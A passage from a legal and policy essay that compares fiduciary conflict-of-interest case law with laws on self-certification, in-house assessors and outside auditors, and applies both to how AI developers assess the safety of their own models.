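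The calculation omits deterrence. If trustees know they can defend self-dealing in court, more of them may attempt it, and the extra attempts may be worse than the original 100. The calculation also assumes that someone sues. Good court procedure does little for a beneficiary who never learns of the transaction or can't afford a lawyer. Langbein recognises the problem of legal costs and would often make a trustee who could have sought advance approval pay the beneficiary's. He is persuasive about what a modern court can find out during a lawsuit, but Leslie is worried about transactions that go unnoticed, so nobody thinks of suing.

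*Liberty in Loyalty*, an article in the Texas Law Review, defends the strict rule on the ground that fiduciary law protects people from domination, meaning subjection to another person's unchecked power. On this view, a beneficiary who depends on a conflicted trustee's goodwill has a complaint even if the trustee behaves well, and would still have one if courts were better at detecting misconduct.

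### Pension plans and the fiduciary with two hats

Applying the strict rule to American pension plans would have forbidden some very common arrangements. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA), which covers most private employers' pension and benefit plans, requires those who run a plan to act solely in the interest of its members. But it also lets an employer's own officers serve as trustees, and leaves courts to police how people act when they hold both roles.

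*Donovan v. Bierwirth* (1982) arose from a takeover bid for Grumman, an aircraft manufacturer. Three of the pension plan's trustees held senior positions at Grumman. They refused to sell the plan's Grumman shares to the bidder and bought more, which helped the company remain independent. The government sued them. Judge Friendly found that they had fallen short of the statute's standard, though he did not hold that their jobs disqualified them. Two of them had already decided, as directors, some of the questions they would face as trustees, and should have seen the difficulty at once. They treated the trustees' meeting casually and took no independent legal advice; their lawyer was a junior Grumman employee who could hardly have told his superiors to resign.

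Friendly added that outside advice would not automatically have excused them, and that resignation may have been the only proper course. He thus treated the conflict as raising the standard of care. The more a decision matters to the fiduciary's employer, the more the fiduciary must do to show independent judgment.

The Supreme Court limited the duty in *Pegram v. Herdrich* (2000). Cynthia Herdrich belonged to a health plan owned by its doctors, who shared its profits. One of them found an inflamed mass in her abdomen but made her wait eight days for a scan at the plan's own facility, and her appendix burst while she waited. She argued that the doctors had breached a fiduciary duty by profiting from withholding care.

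In *Pegram v. Herdrich*, the Supreme Court ruled against the patient. A fiduciary under ERISA may hold two roles, the court said, but must act in only one at a time, and must act as a fiduciary when making fiduciary decisions. It held that Congress had not meant to treat a doctor's mixed judgment about treatment and coverage as a fiduciary decision. The justices also recognized that no method of payment removes the conflict. As Langbein notes, a doctor who charges for each service profits by doing too much, while one on a fixed budget profits by doing too little. Under *Pegram*, a conflict alone is not enough for a claim, because the person must also have been acting as a fiduciary when making the decision.

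### MetLife v. Glenn

The Supreme Court dealt most fully with holding two roles in *Metropolitan Life Insurance Co. v. Glenn* (2008). MetLife ran a disability plan for the retailer Sears. It decided which employees qualified and paid them from its own funds, so it saved money whenever it rejected a claim.

Wanda Glenn, a Sears employee, developed a serious heart condition. MetLife accepted that she could not do her own job and paid her for 24 months. After that, the plan would pay her only if she could not do any suitable job. MetLife also directed her to lawyers who helped her claim government disability benefits, and the federal judge who heard that claim found that she could do no work at all. Three-quarters of the resulting back payment went to MetLife under the plan's rules, and the lawyers received the rest. MetLife then decided that she could do full-time sedentary work and stopped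 paying.

Because the plan gave MetLife discretion, a court had to decide whether MetLife had abused that discretion rather than substitute its own opinion. Justice Breyer's majority opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, addressed whether MetLife had a conflict of interest and what a court should do about it.

All nine justices agreed that there was a conflict. MetLife had argued that an insurer differs from an employer that pays claims itself, because the insurer charges for expected claims in advance and loses business if it gets a reputation for cheating. Breyer accepted that this might reduce the conflict in a particular case. But the employer chooses the insurer, and an employer buying insurance for other people may care more about low prices than accurate decisions.

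MetLife also pointed out that whoever set up the plan had foreseen and approved the conflict. Breyer replied that approval allows a conflicted person to act but does not stop a judge from examining the result more carefully. MetLife could decide Glenn's claim, but its decision did not deserve as much trust as one from somebody with nothing to gain.

Breyer refused to make courts decide every such claim afresh. He cited an estimate that insurers and employers denied health claims from 1.9 million members of these plans each year, while the federal courts received about 257,500 civil cases of all kinds in 2007. He said judges should treat the conflict as one factor among several, which can decide the case when the others are closely balanced. It should count for more, perhaps a great deal more, if the circumstances suggest that it affected the decision, such as when the insurer has a history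 of biased decisions. It should count for less, perhaps nothing, if the insurer has taken active steps to make accurate decisions. Breyer's examples were separating claims staff from those with an interest in the firm's finances, and management checks that penalise mistakes regardless of whom they benefit.

The lower court had set aside MetLife's decision for several reasons, and Breyer found nothing improper in the court's approach. MetLife had encouraged Glenn to tell the government that she could do no work, had taken most of the proceeds when she succeeded, and had then ignored the government's finding and decided that she could work. Both positions saved MetLife money. It had also emphasised one medical report that favoured rejection over more detailed reports that did not, and had not given its own outside experts all the relevant evidence.

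Chief Justice Roberts agreed that MetLife should lose, but thought a conflict should matter only if there was evidence it had influenced the decision. In his view, MetLife's treatment of the evidence was unreasonable whatever its motive. He also pointed out that the plan required MetLife to help members claim government benefits, so an insurer without a conflict would have done the same.

Justice Scalia, joined by Justice Thomas, went further, arguing that a conflict is relevant only to whether a decision-maker acted from a bad motive, and that a reasonable decision is reasonable whoever makes it. He said the majority's approach would require a conflicted trustee with two reasonable options to avoid the one that served its own interest, even if it honestly thought that option was better for the beneficiary.

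Scalia's argument is convincing when a judge can see all the evidence and follow every step, because the judge can then check the conclusion without considering who reached it. But a reviewer often has only the record that the decision-maker assembled, and cannot tell what is missing. The conflict of interest then affects how likely the conclusion is to be true, because it gives the decision-maker a reason to leave evidence out. MetLife's handling of the medical reports is an example. The majority's approach is less predictable than Roberts's or Scalia's, as both complained, but it seems a better guide to how much an outsider should believe the decision-maker.

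### Committees that judge their own company

Delaware's courts face a similar problem when shareholders sue directors on the company's behalf. The board would normally decide whether to pursue such a claim, but the defendants may sit on the board. Companies sometimes give the decision to a *special litigation committee*, a group of directors with no part in the alleged wrongdoing. The committee investigates and may ask the court to dismiss the case.

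In *Zapata Corp. v. Maldonado* (1981), a shareholder had accused officers and directors of altering a share option plan for their own benefit. Four years into the litigation, the board appointed two new outside directors and made them a committee to investigate. They recommended dismissal. The Delaware Supreme Court held that such a committee can have the power to end a lawsuit, but that a judge should test its recommendation in two steps:

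1. The company must prove that the committee was independent, acted in good faith and had reasonable grounds for its conclusions after a reasonable investigation.
2. Even if it does, the judge may apply the court's own business judgment and refuse to dismiss the case.

The second step is unusual because Delaware judges normally avoid making business decisions. The court explained that the committee's members were judging fellow directors who had appointed them, and might feel a "there but for the grace of God go I" empathy. A committee could satisfy every formal requirement and still be too forgiving. The test also puts the burden of proof on the company, reversing the usual presumption in favour of directors.

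*In re Oracle Corp. Derivative Litigation* (2003) concerned what independence means. Shareholders accused four Oracle directors, including chief executive Larry Ellison, of trading on inside information. Oracle's committee consisted of two Stanford professors who had joined the board after the trades. The committee's lawyers interviewed 70 people, and its report of more than 1,100 pages recommended dismissal.

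One defendant was a Stanford professor who had taught one of the committee's members. Another was a prominent Stanford donor, and Ellison had given the university money and discussed giving much more. The committee's report did not disclose many of these ties, which emerged later in the litigation. Both members had tenure and no obvious financial reason to favour the defendants. Vice Chancellor Strine nevertheless held that Oracle had failed to prove their independence. He thought people care about colleagues, institutions and reputations as well as money, and that it would be hard to accuse a colleague or a major benefactor of such serious wrongdoing.

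Strine did not find that the committee had acted in bad faith or reached the wrong answer. The following year he ruled for the remaining defendants after reviewing the evidence himself. The committee may well have been right, but its report could not prove that to someone who doubted its independence.

In March 2025, Delaware's legislature passed amendments that make some conflicted decisions easier to defend. They protect many transactions with directors, officers or controlling shareholders if informed, disinterested directors approve them in good faith and without gross negligence. They also create a strong presumption that a director of a listed company is disinterested if the board has found that the director meets the stock exchange's independence standards. A challenger needs substantial and specific facts to overcome that presumption. Exchange standards focus on employment, payments,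 business dealings and family, so ties like those in *Oracle* could be harder to use against a director.

In *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group* (2026), the Delaware Supreme Court rejected shareholders' argument that the amendments unconstitutionally took power away from the Court of Chancery. The amendments concern the approval of transactions and do not expressly replace the *Zapata* test for committees that seek to end a lawsuit. It remains uncertain how far judges will apply the new presumption in those cases.

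### Judging one's own cause

Courts apply a stricter standard to themselves. In *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927), the mayor of a small village sat as judge, convicted Ed Tumey of illegally possessing alcohol, and fined him $100. The mayor received $12 in costs that he would not have received if he had acquitted Tumey. The village also kept part of the fines.

The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction. Chief Justice Taft asked whether the arrangement would tempt an average person in the judge's position not to hold the balance "nice, clear and true". It did not matter that an honourable mayor could resist the temptation, or that the evidence against Tumey was strong. As in *Aberdeen Railway*, the merits of the decision did not make it valid.

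Two later cases clarify which kinds of stake disqualify a judge. In *Dugan v. Ohio* (1928), the court allowed a mayor to sit as judge because his salary did not depend on convictions and he had little responsibility for the city's finances. In *Ward v. Village of Monroeville* (1972), the mayor received no share of the fines, but he had wide executive powers and fines supplied a large part of the village's income. The court held that his responsibility for the budget alone was too great a temptation. A fixed salary is therefore not enough if the judge is also responsible for a budget that depends on fines.

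In *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), the court declined to apply this reasoning to everyone who performs two functions. Wisconsin's medical board investigated a doctor and then planned a hearing on whether to suspend his licence. The doctor argued that the board could not fairly judge charges that arose from its own investigation. The court unanimously disagreed. It applied a "presumption of honesty and integrity" to officials who judge cases, and required a challenger to show that the risk of bias or prejudgment was too high in practice. It noted that judges often issue an arrest warrant and later preside over the same person's trial.

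The board in *Withrow* had no apparent financial interest in the doctor's guilt, while the mayor in *Tumey* earned $12 from a conviction. People who investigate and judge the same matter can become attached to their first opinion, but the courts treat that as less dangerous than a financial stake.

### What transfers to AI developers

None of these decisions prevents a typical AI developer from assessing its own models. The constitutional rule in *Tumey* restrains governments, not private companies, and the trust cases require a fiduciary relationship. A developer's directors usually owe no fiduciary duty to the public, and exposing the public to danger does not create one. Langbein quotes the scholar Lionel Smith's example of a pedestrian on a crossing, who is extremely vulnerable to motorists but is protected only by the ordinary law of negligence.

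The legal form of the leading companies does little to make their directors answerable to the public. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and so is OpenAI's main operating company. Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. But under the Delaware statute, directors owe no duty to the public on account of that benefit, and only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the balancing requirement.

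A charter, a trust or a binding agreement can create stricter duties. Trustees with powers over a developer must follow the terms of their trust, and a state can enforce commitments a company makes to it, such as those in OpenAI's agreement with California. When a charity is involved, the state's attorney general is often the main enforcer. Langbein observes that a trustee of a charitable trust who gets the attorney general's approval for a conflicted transaction has practical immunity, so much depends on how carefully the attorney general reviews the transaction.

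Elsewhere, the cases are not binding, but they offer reasons, and Eldon's seems to apply quite well. Readers of a system card usually cannot rerun the tests on the same version of the model, inspect the failed tests or question the staff. Langbein replied that courts can now compel disclosure and cross-examine witnesses, but those powers are available only after somebody has sued. So even if a developer keeps excellent records, the public may be in much the same position as Eldon's beneficiary.

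The traditional exceptions are also mostly absent. Nobody asks the public to consent to a release, and no court reviews it in advance. A settlor who appoints a conflicted trustee knowingly accepts the risk on the trust's behalf, but a developer under a voluntary framework accepts the conflict only on its own behalf, so its acceptance does not reassure outsiders.

A good argument against banning self-assessment outright is that the developer, like a relative at a patient's bedside, often knows most about the matter, and excluding it would lose that knowledge. But courts and doctors can refuse to follow the relative's decision. Langbein's own proposal would also be demanding if a legislature applied it to AI. The developer could assess its model, but would have to prove to an impartial body that the release was sound, and failing to prove it would count against release.

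### Applying Glenn to a model-safety team

*Glenn* is the most practical guide to judging a self-assessment that the law permits. Each circumstance that Breyer or the lower court considered has a rough equivalent when an outsider is deciding how much to trust the approval of a new model by its developer's internal safety team.

| Circumstance in *Glenn* | Equivalent for a model-safety team | Weight of the conflict |
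|---|---|---|
| A history of biased decisions | Earlier approvals that incidents or outside tests contradicted | More |
| Inconsistent positions that both save money | Advertising a model's ability to work alone for days, then claiming it lacks the autonomy that would require safeguards | More |
| Ignoring a contrary official finding | Dismissing an outside evaluator's warning without giving reasons | More |
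| Giving experts incomplete evidence | Showing reviewers a summary that leaves out failed tests | More |
| Separating claims staff from finance staff | Keeping the team's pay, budget and promotions independent of launches | Less |
| Penalising errors whomever they benefit | Checks that count both missed dangers and false alarms | Less |

Separation is harder to achieve in an AI developer than in an insurance company. A claims handler at a large insurer gains almost nothing from rejecting one more claim, but a safety researcher who owns shares in a developer may gain a lot from a successful launch, even without ever speaking to the sales staff. Effective separation would therefore have to cover shares and bonuses as well as reporting lines. It might also need to account for friendship and loyalty, since *Oracle* suggests that people who work closely together find it hard to condemn one another's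 projects.

The separation between safety and commercial roles must also cover whoever makes the final decision. At OpenAI that is normally the chief executive, who answers for revenue as well as safety, much as the mayor in *Ward* answered for the village's budget. Even a fully independent safety team would only be advising someone with a conflict of interest. OpenAI's board can reverse the decision, but how much this helps depends on what the directors see and how free they are of similar conflicts.

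Penalties for inaccuracy are harder to apply at an AI developer than at an insurer, because the developer's mistakes are harder to count. An insurer decides thousands of claims, so a manager can have someone else decide a sample of them again and count the mistakes in each direction. A developer releases only a few major models a year. If its team wrongly approves one, the harm may take months to appear or may never come to light. If the team wrongly blocks a model, nobody learns that it was safe, but managers notice the cost of the delay immediately. Without deliberate correction, the team is likely to hear much more about its false alarms than about the dangers it missed.

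A developer could correct for this by creating its own test cases. It could plant known flaws in some experimental models, mix those models with sound ones and measure how many of each the team passes. This would estimate the pass rates that an outsider needs to judge how strongly a pass indicates that a model is sound. The estimates would still be less reliable for flaws that nobody had thought to plant.

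A developer's record can also count in its favour. Under *Glenn*, OpenAI's delays to Astra and its unwelcome disclosures about the model would somewhat reduce the weight given to its conflict of interest. The reduction would be smaller for its finding that the safeguards were sufficient.

In *Glenn*, Breyer observed that the record contained little about MetLife's efforts to ensure accuracy, and MetLife received no credit for any it had made. Justice Kennedy thought this unfair because MetLife could not have known that such evidence would matter, and he would have sent the case back so that MetLife could supply some. An AI developer today has less excuse for omitting such evidence, because it can learn from *Glenn* that it may matter. If it wants outsiders to give less weight to its conflict of interest, it can publish who sets the safety team's pay, who can overrule the team and how often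 the team's past approvals have proved wrong.

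## Statutes that permit self-certification or require an outside assessor

Courts usually examine a conflict of interest after something has gone wrong, but a legislature can decide in advance who may assess a product. It can let the company declare its own product safe, assign the assessment to a separate unit inside the company, or require an outside body to do it. Many statutes combine these options, and most of those that require an outside assessor let the company choose and pay the assessor.

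### The European Union's product rules

Decision 768/2008/EC is a template that EU legislators use when they write product laws. It contains a menu of assessment procedures called *modules*. Under Module A, or *internal production control*, the manufacturer does everything itself:

1. It compiles technical documentation, including an analysis of the product's risks, that would let an authority check whether the product meets the legal requirements.
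2. It controls production so that every item matches the documentation.
3. It attaches the CE mark, signs a declaration of conformity and keeps the papers for ten years.

Nobody outside the company has to check any of this before the product goes on sale. This is self-certification in the strict sense, because the declaration the manufacturer signs on its "sole responsibility" has legal effect. National authorities can later demand the documentation and order an unsafe product off the market.

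Other modules involve a *notified body*, which is an outside organisation, often a private company, that a member state has judged competent to assess products. Under Module B it examines a specimen of the product, and under Module H it approves and audits the manufacturer's whole quality system. The manufacturer chooses the notified body and pays its fees. The body may not design, make or sell the products it assesses, and the pay of its senior managers and assessors may not depend on the number or results of their assessments. The pay rule applies only to individuals, and the body itself still earns more if it attracts more clients.

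Under the Decision, legislators should match the module to the danger and avoid needless burdens. A toymaker, for example, may self-certify under Module A if it follows harmonised standards, which are detailed specifications that European standards organisations write at the European Commission's request. If no standard covers the toy, or the maker departs from one, a notified body must examine the toy. Self-certification is less worrying when the company only has to apply a precise test that someone else wrote, whereas frontier AI developers mostly write their own tests.

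Two further modules, A1 and A2, add product tests to Module A. The manufacturer can have them done by a notified body or by an *accredited in-house body*, which is the EU's version of a separated internal unit. Article R21 of the Decision sets strict conditions for it:

- It must be a distinct part of the company, with reporting lines that ensure its impartiality.
- It may not help to design, make, supply, install, operate or maintain the products it assesses, or do anything else that might conflict with its independent judgment.
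- It may work only for its own company.
- A national accreditation body must accredit it.

The last condition is probably the most important, because any company can show a separate safety team on an organisation chart, but Article R21 also requires it to convince an outsider that the separation is real. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group would probably fail, since its members are company leaders whom the chief executive appoints and can overrule.

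The 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 17020, the international standard for inspection bodies, makes similar distinctions between three types of body. A Type A body is independent of everyone with an interest in the item it inspects, including the maker, buyer and user. A Type B body belongs to a larger organisation and inspects only for that organisation, but its inspectors take no part in designing, making or using the items. A Type C body may also inspect for outside customers, and its organisation may design or make the same items, provided different people do the two jobs. An accredited in-house body closely resembles Type B. American aviation law is more permissive in letting some of a manufacturer's own staff make findings on the regulator's behalf.

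### Data protection officers and financial auditors

Other laws restrict an assessor's other duties. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires many organisations to appoint a data protection officer, who monitors how they handle personal data. The officer may be an employee, but the organisation may not tell the officer how to do the job, or dismiss or penalise the officer for doing it. Under Article 38(6), the officer may have other duties only if these create no conflict of interests.

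The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this rule in *X-FAB Dresden* (2023). A German company had removed its data protection officer because he also chaired the works council, which represents employees. The court held that a conflict of interest may exist if an officer's other duties would involve deciding why and how personal data is processed. It left national courts to apply this test. Later that year, Germany's Federal Labour Court held that one person cannot normally hold both posts, because a works council decides which personal data to demand from the employer and how to use it.

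The man's honesty was irrelevant because the courts asked only whether he would be monitoring his own decisions. Under a comparable rule for AI developers, anyone who decides how to train a model or when to release it could not also judge whether it is safe.

The American rules for financial auditors are more detailed. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. Under the Act:

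- An audit firm may not sell bookkeeping, valuations, internal audit and several other services to a listed company whose accounts it audits.
- The partner in charge must step aside after five years.
- The firm may not audit a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on that company's audit for the firm in the previous year.
- A committee of independent directors hires, pays and oversees the auditor.
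- A public board inspects audit firms and can discipline them.

The Act also combines self-assessment with outside assessment. Management must assess the company's controls over financial reporting, and at larger companies the auditor must then give its own opinion on those controls. The auditor still has a conflict of interest because the company pays it, but the Act limits what else the audit firm can gain from the client and takes the choice of auditor away from the managers whose accounts the firm will examine.

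### High-risk systems under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies the product model to "high-risk" AI systems. These include systems used in eight listed areas, such as hiring, education, policing and biometrics (which covers face recognition). For seven of the eight areas, Article 43 prescribes the internal control procedure in Annex VI, which does not involve a notified body. The *provider*, normally the company that developed the system, verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, checks the technical documentation against the rules for high-risk systems, and confirms that its design process and monitoring plans match that documentation.

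Under the EU AI Act, a provider of biometric systems can self-certify only if it fully applies harmonised standards or, where the Commission has adopted them, common specifications. Otherwise it must follow Annex VII, under which a notified body assesses its quality system and documentation. The body can examine the training and test data, and can run its own tests if it finds the provider's unsatisfactory. If all other reasonable ways of checking compliance fail, it can also obtain access to the model. If the system complies, the body issues a certificate and then carries out periodic audits. Providers normally choose their own notified body, but a public authority acts as the notified body when the customer is a police, immigration or asylum authority. AI in a regulated product, such as a medical device, follows that product's existing assessment procedure.

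The duties were due to begin in August 2026 for the listed areas and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products. Amendments have postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Passing either procedure lets the provider put its system on the market but does not transfer its liability. By signing the declaration of conformity, the provider accepts responsibility for the system's compliance. Under new EU product liability rules, which cover software sold from December 2026, a court must presume that a product was defective if an injured person shows that it failed to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage they suffered. A company that met every requirement can still be held liable.

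### The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

The AI Act does not usually treat a frontier model as a high-risk system in its own right, but it places separate duties on providers of general-purpose models that could cause "systemic risk", roughly meaning serious harm across the EU. These providers must evaluate their models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act leaves the details to a Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a signatory can use the code to show that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused.

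In addition to running their own tests, signatories must have qualified independent outsiders evaluate the model, with two exceptions. A signatory does not need outsiders if it can show the model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process. It is also excused if it searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and still failed to appoint anyone suitable. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

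The second exception is understandable while competent evaluators are scarce, but the provider judges who is suitable and sets the terms of the work, so a demanding security requirement or a short timetable could rule out every evaluator. The code's criteria for evaluators concern expertise and information security, and it has no detailed list of barred financial ties like the one in Sarbanes-Oxley. The Commission can check the provider's judgment by demanding information, evaluating a model itself or appointing independent experts to do so. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

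### American state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, leaves the assessment to the developer. Its most demanding duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the same main thresholds as in the newer Illinois statute (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Such a company must publish and follow a safety framework, but it decides what the framework commits it to. When it releases a new model, it must summarise its risk assessments and describe how far outsiders took part, though the law does not require any outside involvement. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, including a breach of the company's own framework. A watchdog group has already accused OpenAI of such a breach.

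New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has a similar structure. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that neither New York nor California requires independent audits. New York's act also expressly bars private lawsuits over violations, while California's has no comparable provision, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to retain a third party every year, starting in 2028, to audit its compliance. The developer chooses and pays the auditor but may not tie any payment to the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published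 documents, though the developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no copies. The report must describe material deviations, assess the developer's internal controls and disclose any conflicts of interest among the auditors. The developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days.

The Illinois audit covers only compliance with the statute's framework and disclosure rules. The auditor must determine whether the developer wrote a framework covering the required topics and followed it. A developer whose framework promised only a few easy tests could receive a clean report by running them. The same part of the statute bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an auditor could also question the developer's safety claims, but the ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

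The Illinois rules on independence are also much less extensive than Sarbanes-Oxley's. They contain no rotation requirement, no express ban on selling the client other services, no role for independent directors in choosing the auditor, and no public body that inspects auditors. The statute refers to "generally accepted auditing standards", which are well established for financial accounts but barely exist for frontier AI.

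The penalties are modest. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company the audit rule covers, with revenue of $500 million, the penalty for a first violation is at most 0.2% of annual revenue. A published finding of non-compliance might harm a company more than the penalty by damaging its reputation, and it would give the attorney general a starting point for a case.

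A clean audit does not protect the developer from claims by injured people. The statute gives them no new right to sue, but it leaves every other legal duty and remedy in place. Those other duties matter because Illinois words the audit rule as a duty to *retain* an auditor. The English taxi and laboratory cases suggest that a company that only has to arrange a service may not be liable for the supplier's negligence. But the developer still has an ordinary duty to take reasonable care, which hiring an auditor does not discharge.

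### California's laws on auditors

California took a different approach in September 2026, when its governor signed two bills that regulate auditors without requiring any developer to hire one. As enacted, *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) gives a state agency until January 2028 to develop criteria for designating *independent verification organisations*, private bodies with expertise in assessing AI risks. These organisations may charge clients market rates, but their fees may not depend on the result. They must be free of the client's control, and the agency's procedures for suspending or removing them must account for conflicts of interest.

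The nonprofit Fathom sponsored the bill (California Office of Senate Floor Analyses, 2026), an earlier version of which would have protected developers from some lawsuits. Under the final statute, an audit under an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim that an AI system caused harm. A developer can show the audit to a court as evidence of care, and the injured person can argue that the audit was poor. The Supreme Court took a similar approach in *Glenn*, where the safeguards around a decision affected its weight without settling the case.

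The companion law has more detailed conflict-of-interest rules. *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) requires anyone who conducts a "covered" audit, meaning an audit of the controls a company needs to comply with state law, to register with the state from January 2029. Auditors may not have any interest or relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. They also may not evaluate systems or controls they helped build, or assign anyone who worked on the audited matter for the client in the past 12 months. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's standards instead.

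An earlier version of the bill would have barred auditors from taking a job with the client for 12 months after an audit. The enacted version bans job negotiations only while the audit is in progress, so an auditor who hopes for a job can start negotiating as soon as the audit ends. The law also does not seem to cover a group that only measures a model's dangerous capabilities, because such measurement is not an audit of controls needed for legal compliance.

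The California Chamber of Commerce and others objected that an earlier version of the bill would impose audits before comprehensive standards or qualified auditors existed, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. The final law partly addresses this objection by requiring no audits and delaying registration until 2029. The shortage remains a problem, however, because Illinois will require annual audits a year before California's register has to open.

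### The White House Accord and Congress

The federal government has relied on voluntary arrangements. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking developers for a month of access to advanced models before release, instead of the 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The government could therefore act as an assessor, but the framework for these reviews was confidential. In September a coalition urged the president to publish it, in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026).

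Later that month Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its provisions. Each company promises to monitor its models, assign an internal team to check that the monitoring works, work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee receive reports from both.

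The accord therefore combines internal and outside assessment, much as Sarbanes-Oxley does, but lacks the rules that make such a structure effective. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the agreement establishes no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. The companies will develop the standards themselves at regular meetings. The quoted provisions do not define independence or require a company to publish its auditor's findings.

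By the start of December 2026, Congress had considered binding rules but passed none. The main proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July with support from both parties. It would make the largest developers hire licensed verification organisations to audit their risk management and report to federal overseers. It would also stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in several areas, including third-party audits. On 19 November Trahan published an outline, but not the full text, of a revised bill that would let more protective state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The original version could have displaced Illinois's audit rule.

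Any bill that does not pass before the present Congress ends in early January will have to be reintroduced in the next one, when Democrats will control both chambers. Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), finds bipartisan support for mandatory risk rules but expects divided government to make the scope and timing of any law uncertain. Representative Pramila Jayapal has outlined a stricter scheme but has not yet introduced it as a bill. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), executives would certify safety every quarter under penalty of perjury, and high-risk systems would also have to pass government tests before release. Her plan keeps self-certification, but an executive who signs a false certificate could be personally prosecuted.

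| Rule | Who assesses | Who chooses and pays | Barred ties | Does passing reduce liability? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Annex VI | Provider | Provider | None | No |
| AI Act, Annex VII | Notified body | Provider, except for some public customers | Involvement in the system; economic interest in it | No |
| EU Code of Practice | Provider and, with exceptions, outside evaluators | Provider | Must be independent; no detailed list | No, but helps to show compliance with the AI Act |
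| California SB 53 | Developer | Developer | None | No |
| California SB 813 | Designated verifier, if a developer wants one | Developer | Client control; result-based fees | Not directly, but a court may consider the audit |
| California AB 1405 | Registered auditor, for covered audits | Client | Impairing interests; auditing own work; recent employment | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Developer | Developer | None | No |
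| Illinois SB 315 | Developer assesses the model; outsider audits compliance | Developer | Financial interests; result-based fees | No |
| White House Accord | Internal team and outside auditor | Developer, apparently | Must be independent; no detailed list | No |

### Licensed private verifiers

Several of these laws and bills draw on the idea that governments should license private companies as assessors. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set out a version called *regulatory markets* in 2023. In their version, the government chooses the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum acceptable risk of a certain kind of accident. It then licenses private regulators that compete to find the best ways of achieving those outcomes, and each developer must hire one. A private regulator that fails to deliver the outcomes can lose its licence. Fathom's model legislation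 instead makes participation optional and rewards it with partial protection from lawsuits.

The main argument for this system is competence. Legislators and officials understand frontier models less well than the developers do, and any detailed rules they write may soon be outdated. Private verifiers can pay technical experts more than a government agency can, and competition gives them a reason to develop better tests. The state would still make the political decision about how much risk to accept.

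In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl replies that verifiers will compete to be fast, cheap and easy to satisfy, because the developer is the customer. He compares them with credit rating agencies, whose clients could take their business elsewhere if they disliked a rating. Losing its licence is a weak threat to a verifier if the harm emerges years later, and governments may hesitate to close one when few others exist. He also notes that Fathom's verifiers, unlike Hadfield and Clark's, could not impose meaningful penalties short of refusing certification, which would lose them the client.

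Buyers do not necessarily correct this. Someone who buys a building wants it to meet the fire code because a fire would destroy their property. But a business that buys access to an AI model may care little whether the model could help a stranger make a weapon. It might even prefer a lenient verifier if that means fewer refusals and more features.

A legislature could have the state assign verifiers at random, so that developers could not choose their own. Scholl thinks this would destroy the competition that is supposed to improve the tests, but that seems too pessimistic, because the state could give more work to verifiers that perform better. It could measure performance by planting flaws and seeing whether verifiers find them, as a developer could do with its own safety team. Verifiers would then compete for the state's approval instead of the developers'. But officials would need enough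 expertise to run those trials, and much of the original appeal of using verifiers was that the government would not need such expertise.

Existing schemes have not adopted this solution. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* observes that developers would typically select and pay their verifiers under the FRONTIER Act and the similar state proposals. It also describes a pilot scheme in Connecticut, where the state may approve up to five verifiers whose certificates would help companies in court without fully shielding them. This partial protection makes lenient assessments more harmful to the public than they would be if certificates were purely informational, because a bad assessment could make it harder for an injured person to win damages.

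### Mandatory insurance

LawAI's alternative is to make developers buy liability insurance. An insurer also gets its money from the developer, but it has to pay if it underestimates the danger. It therefore has a reason to investigate models, charge more for risky ones and refuse to cover the worst.

Suppose a verifier and an insurer would each earn $2 million from accepting a model that has a 1% chance of causing a $1 billion disaster. If the disaster happens, the verifier loses a licence worth $50 million, so its expected loss is $500,000 and it expects to profit from accepting the model. The insurer would have to pay the full $1 billion, so its expected loss is $10 million and it should refuse or charge much more. But if the policy pays at most $100 million, the insurer's expected loss falls to $1 million and it also expects to profit.

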